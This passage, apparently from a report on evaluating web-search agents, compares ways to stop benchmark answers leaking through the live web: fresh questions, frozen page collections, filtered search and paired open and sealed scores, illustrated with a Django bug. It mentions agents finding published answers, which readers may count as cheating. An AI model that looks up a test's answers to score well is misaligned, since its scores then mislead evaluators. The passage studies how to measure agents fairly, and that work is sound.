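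*Recent questions* suit tests of web search, where finding the answer is the task. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions written by people about obscure facts from the previous 90 days, such as sports results, earthquakes and newly disclosed software flaws. Reviewers discarded a question if they could find older pages that replaced all the recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. On questions from BrowseComp, the older benchmark, the models tested without tools got between 20% and 44% right in at least one of four attempts.

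With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 14 to 36. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new ones are probably not much harder to research. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last on BrowseComp to sixth on the new set, but the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.74, so BrowseComp was still of some use for comparing models.

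*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the lower scores mainly to agents' habit of guessing an answer from memory and using the web to confirm it, so the scores don't measure leaks alone. Recent questions also lose their advantage over time, because later models can train on them and other sites can copy them. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) therefore has agents write new questions from the live web, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of them without tools. Using agents makes it practical to replace questions often, but someone still needs to check that each question has one correct answer.

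A *frozen collection* replaces the web with a fixed set of saved pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one with 100,195 documents, covering 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence, and the researchers added misleading pages from related searches. They dropped the other questions because o3 supplied no usable evidence, a page couldn't be saved, or the evidence failed the human check. This may have removed some of the hardest questions.

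Every agent searches the same pages, so researchers can separate the model's effect on the score from the search engine's. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a search that compares meanings. On the live web, researchers could mistake a gap that large for a difference between models.

These restrictions make the search artificial, because somebody chose the pages for their relation to the questions and, to save money, the standard tool shows only the beginning of each one. When Chen, Ma and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. They also enlarged the collection nearly a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents, and found that the better search method kept its advantage. But they tested this with only two weak models, whose best scores were about 10%, so the result is weak evidence of how strong agents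 would cope with more clutter. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark that has the same questions but a collection of about 553 million documents, which other researchers had built independently of the benchmark. That is closer to the real web, but a collection this large needs its own check for copies of the test.

Removing pages can also make models score lower than they would with no search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* describes an experiment in which six models searched the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection after researchers had removed every page that supported the answers. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. The fruitless searches apparently led them away from answers they already knew. A sealed run in which the search tool finds nothing useful can therefore exaggerate the apparent effect of a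 leak.

*Filtered live search* spares evaluators from building a collection, but the web keeps changing, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Filters can also remove legitimate evidence along with the answers, and those used by Pang and colleagues may have done so. Filtering works better when answers appear in a few known places than when they have spread widely.

*Paired scores* show the trade-off, as in the open and sealed results that Jain published for each model. Some of the gap between the two scores could be honest help that the seal removed, though readers may attribute all of it to cheating. A third run with the web open and the known answer pages blocked would separate the two effects, at least roughly. If an agent scored 85% open, 74% filtered and 70% sealed, about 11 points would come from the blocked answers and 4 from other uses of the web. If the filter missed any copies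 of the answers, the 11-point estimate would be too low.

### The Django bug under each compromise

A filter is the weakest choice for the bug in `authenticate()`. The two-line fix is on GitHub, in every later release and in an unknown number of copies, and a filter fails if it misses any of them. A more recent bug wouldn't help, because its fix would also be online as soon as the developers published it.

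A frozen collection works well because the developers' situation is easy to reconstruct. The evaluator can supply the Django manual for that version, the commits up to the bug report, and the packages available on that day. The evaluator can also add, as files, any screenshots or pages that the bug report links to, unless they discuss the fix. The agent can then read the history and install software much as the developers did. It loses access to the rest of the web, including forum posts that might have explained a related problem. Before the first run, the evaluator should apply the developers' fix inside the sealed environment and confirm that it passes.

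Writing new tasks would let agents keep access to the live web. An evaluator could take an open Django bug, write a fix and tests privately, run the agents, and only then submit the fix to the project. The agents could use every normal tool, because there would be no published fix to find. The method is slow, and it fails if someone else fixes the bug first, so it would suit a small set of tasks used to check the results of a larger sealed benchmark.

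To support a claim that an agent can repair bugs nobody has fixed, the headline score should come from the frozen environment or the new tasks. An open run on the old bug is still worth reporting alongside it under a different name, because some buyers want an agent that finds an existing fix and applies it correctly.
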